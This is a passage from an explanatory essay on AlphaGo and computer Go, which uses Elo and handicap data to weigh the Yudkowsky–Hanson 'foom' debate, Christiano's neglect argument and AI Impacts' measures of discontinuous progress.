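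Brooks took this example from image recognition, but Go has similar ones. Schraudolph and colleagues built convolution and symmetries into their 1994 network, which greatly reduced the number of games it needed. DeepMind's procedure for training the value network was also a human invention.

Sutton and Brooks disagree less about the facts than they might seem to. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks have convolution and certain symmetries built in, but considers these minor compared with the knowledge that researchers abandoned. Brooks wants to count these built-in features as part of the total effort a solution requires.

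Brooks also objected that the cost of training was putting AI out of reach of individuals and even large university departments. This was true of AlphaZero in Go, but KataGo cut the cost about fiftyfold that same year. Most of the known savings came from the kind of ingenuity Brooks had in mind, and programmers may have to repeat some of that work for other games, such as chess.

### A simple program and one laboratory's lead

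The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull ahead of the rest of the world, an event Yudkowsky called "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised components from many companies. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) considered AlphaGo Zero evidence against Hanson's view.

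AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessor, used nothing people had learned about Go over centuries, and played better. One laboratory built it without components from a wider market. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could do the same, the reason had to be Google's TPUs, DeepMind's expertise in using existing ideas such as residual networks, or both. In two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. Yudkowsky admitted he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

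Some of this overstates the speed. Programs given a four-stone head start had been beating leading professionals since 2012. AlphaGo Zero took three days to overtake the version that beat Lee Sedol, but it played 4.9 million games in that time, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. DeepMind fitted those games into three days by running a very large number of chips at once.

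Later events suggest that expertise mattered more than special chips. Once DeepMind had published its method, Facebook reproduced it on ordinary GPUs.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that the design of a simple tool can matter a great deal, but that software that does many kinds of work usually combines many tools in complicated ways, with most of its value in the details. In an earlier post, *How Different AGI Software*, he had accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes make a large advance in one product, though such advances are rare and most gains come from many small improvements.

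Go has examples of both kinds of progress. The policy network, the value network, the combined network and the residual design each added about 500 to 900 Elo points in DeepMind's tests. But KataGo's more efficient training came from many techniques, and none of those that Wu tested separately reduced training time by more than 40%. Much of AlphaGo's improvement between the first trial in 2014 and the tests of 2015 also came from engineering around the network, which fits Hanson's account better than Yudkowsky's.

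### A field with little investment

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, offered a different explanation in a written exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021. He argued that rapid progress in Go was possible because people had invested so little in it. Progress becomes fairly smooth when many people compete to improve something, because they find the easy gains early, but a large team that enters a field with few people can make years of progress at once.

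Christiano estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 4 or 5 stones stronger than the programs of 2012, which played at 4 to 5 dan. About one of those stones came from extra computing power during play, and the gain was close to the earlier trend of one stone a year. AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead of the trend. It was about 3,200 Elo points above the 2012 programs, a gain that would have taken 16 years at 200 points a year but took 5. That put it 11 years ahead of schedule, which Christiano adjusted to about 10 after allowing for hardware and for the way games between related programs exaggerate differences in strength.

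Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen in hindsight to measure progress in stones because it made the progress look smooth. He thought that going from 5-dan amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano answered that the trend in stones had been published before AlphaGo existed. Yudkowsky was right that the choice of scale matters, since a stone is worth more Elo points at the professional level than at the amateur level.

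The evidence on investment supports Christiano. The leading programs had one to three main developers, and even Facebook left most of its Go work to one researcher. Yudkowsky's broader answer was that people often fail to invest in good opportunities, even in financial markets with a lot of money at stake. If so, neglect like that in Go may be common, and sudden jumps may be common too.

Another objection, from one reader of the exchange, is that the argument depends on how a field is defined. Few people worked on Go programs in 2014, but large companies were already spending heavily on deep learning. AlphaGo was a jump in computer Go but a fairly natural application of progress in deep learning. This fits the way DeepMind began the project, with a method from image recognition and a colleague who had helped develop it.

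The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* asks whether the jump would have happened if Go had offered an economic incentive. It suggests that researchers could in theory find out, and compares this to a proposed experiment. In that experiment, a modern researcher would use modern hardware but only the understanding of neural networks available in the 1970s or 1980s. The closest existing test in Go is DeepMind's version with rollouts and no networks, which combined a 2006 method with 2015 hardware. It was still weaker than Crazy Stone, but it does not show what a well-paid team might have invented in those nine years.

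### Whether AlphaGo broke the trend

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Its page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, on AI able to match people across a wide range of work, proposes measuring a jump by the number of years of earlier progress it represents. Jumps of more than about ten years are rare in any technology. The group had heard that AlphaZero was such a jump, at least in playing several games with one system, but had not investigated. It also asked whether anybody had previously worked toward that goal, since a jump in a neglected area is weak evidence about fields where people have worked hard.

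The table applies the same measure to Go, using DeepMind's ratings. This assumes that Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 represents the middle of 2015 and that programs would otherwise have gained one dan, or 230 points, a year.

| Program | Lead over Crazy Stone | Years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 1,211 | 5.3 | 5 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 1,810 | 7.9 | 7 |
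| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 3,256 | 14.2 | 12 |

Only AlphaGo Zero was more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and its rating probably exaggerates its lead. Handicap games put the win over Lee Sedol only two years ahead, since a gain of one stone a year from 2014 would have led to such a win in 2018. That estimate ignores how far AlphaGo exceeded the level needed to win. The jump also looks larger when compared with the slower progress of 2012 to 2014.

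Public surprise is not a reliable measure either, because it depends on when people make their forecasts. On two forecasting websites, the estimated chance that AlphaGo would beat Lee was about 65% just before the match, when its win over Fan Hui was already public.

Chess, which attracted more programmers and had a market for commercial programs, progressed more smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years, and part of it came from a change of hardware. Grace's 2013 survey reports that the association moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time, and that the average program gained 120 points, more than two years of progress at the usual 50 points a year. The smoothness of these ratings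 supports Christiano's argument, although they cover programs for ordinary computers and leave out Deep Blue, the chess project most like AlphaGo.

AlphaGo's arrival looks less sudden over a longer period. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimated that programs took more than 30 years to go from human beginner level, which they had passed by 1987, to superhuman play in 2017. DeepMind's programs covered the last part of that range in about two years.

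AI Impacts also gives a general reason to doubt that more hardware will produce sudden gains. If researchers could improve a system cheaply by adding hardware, they would probably have done so already. Go researchers had not done so, although suitable graphics cards had been affordable for about five years.
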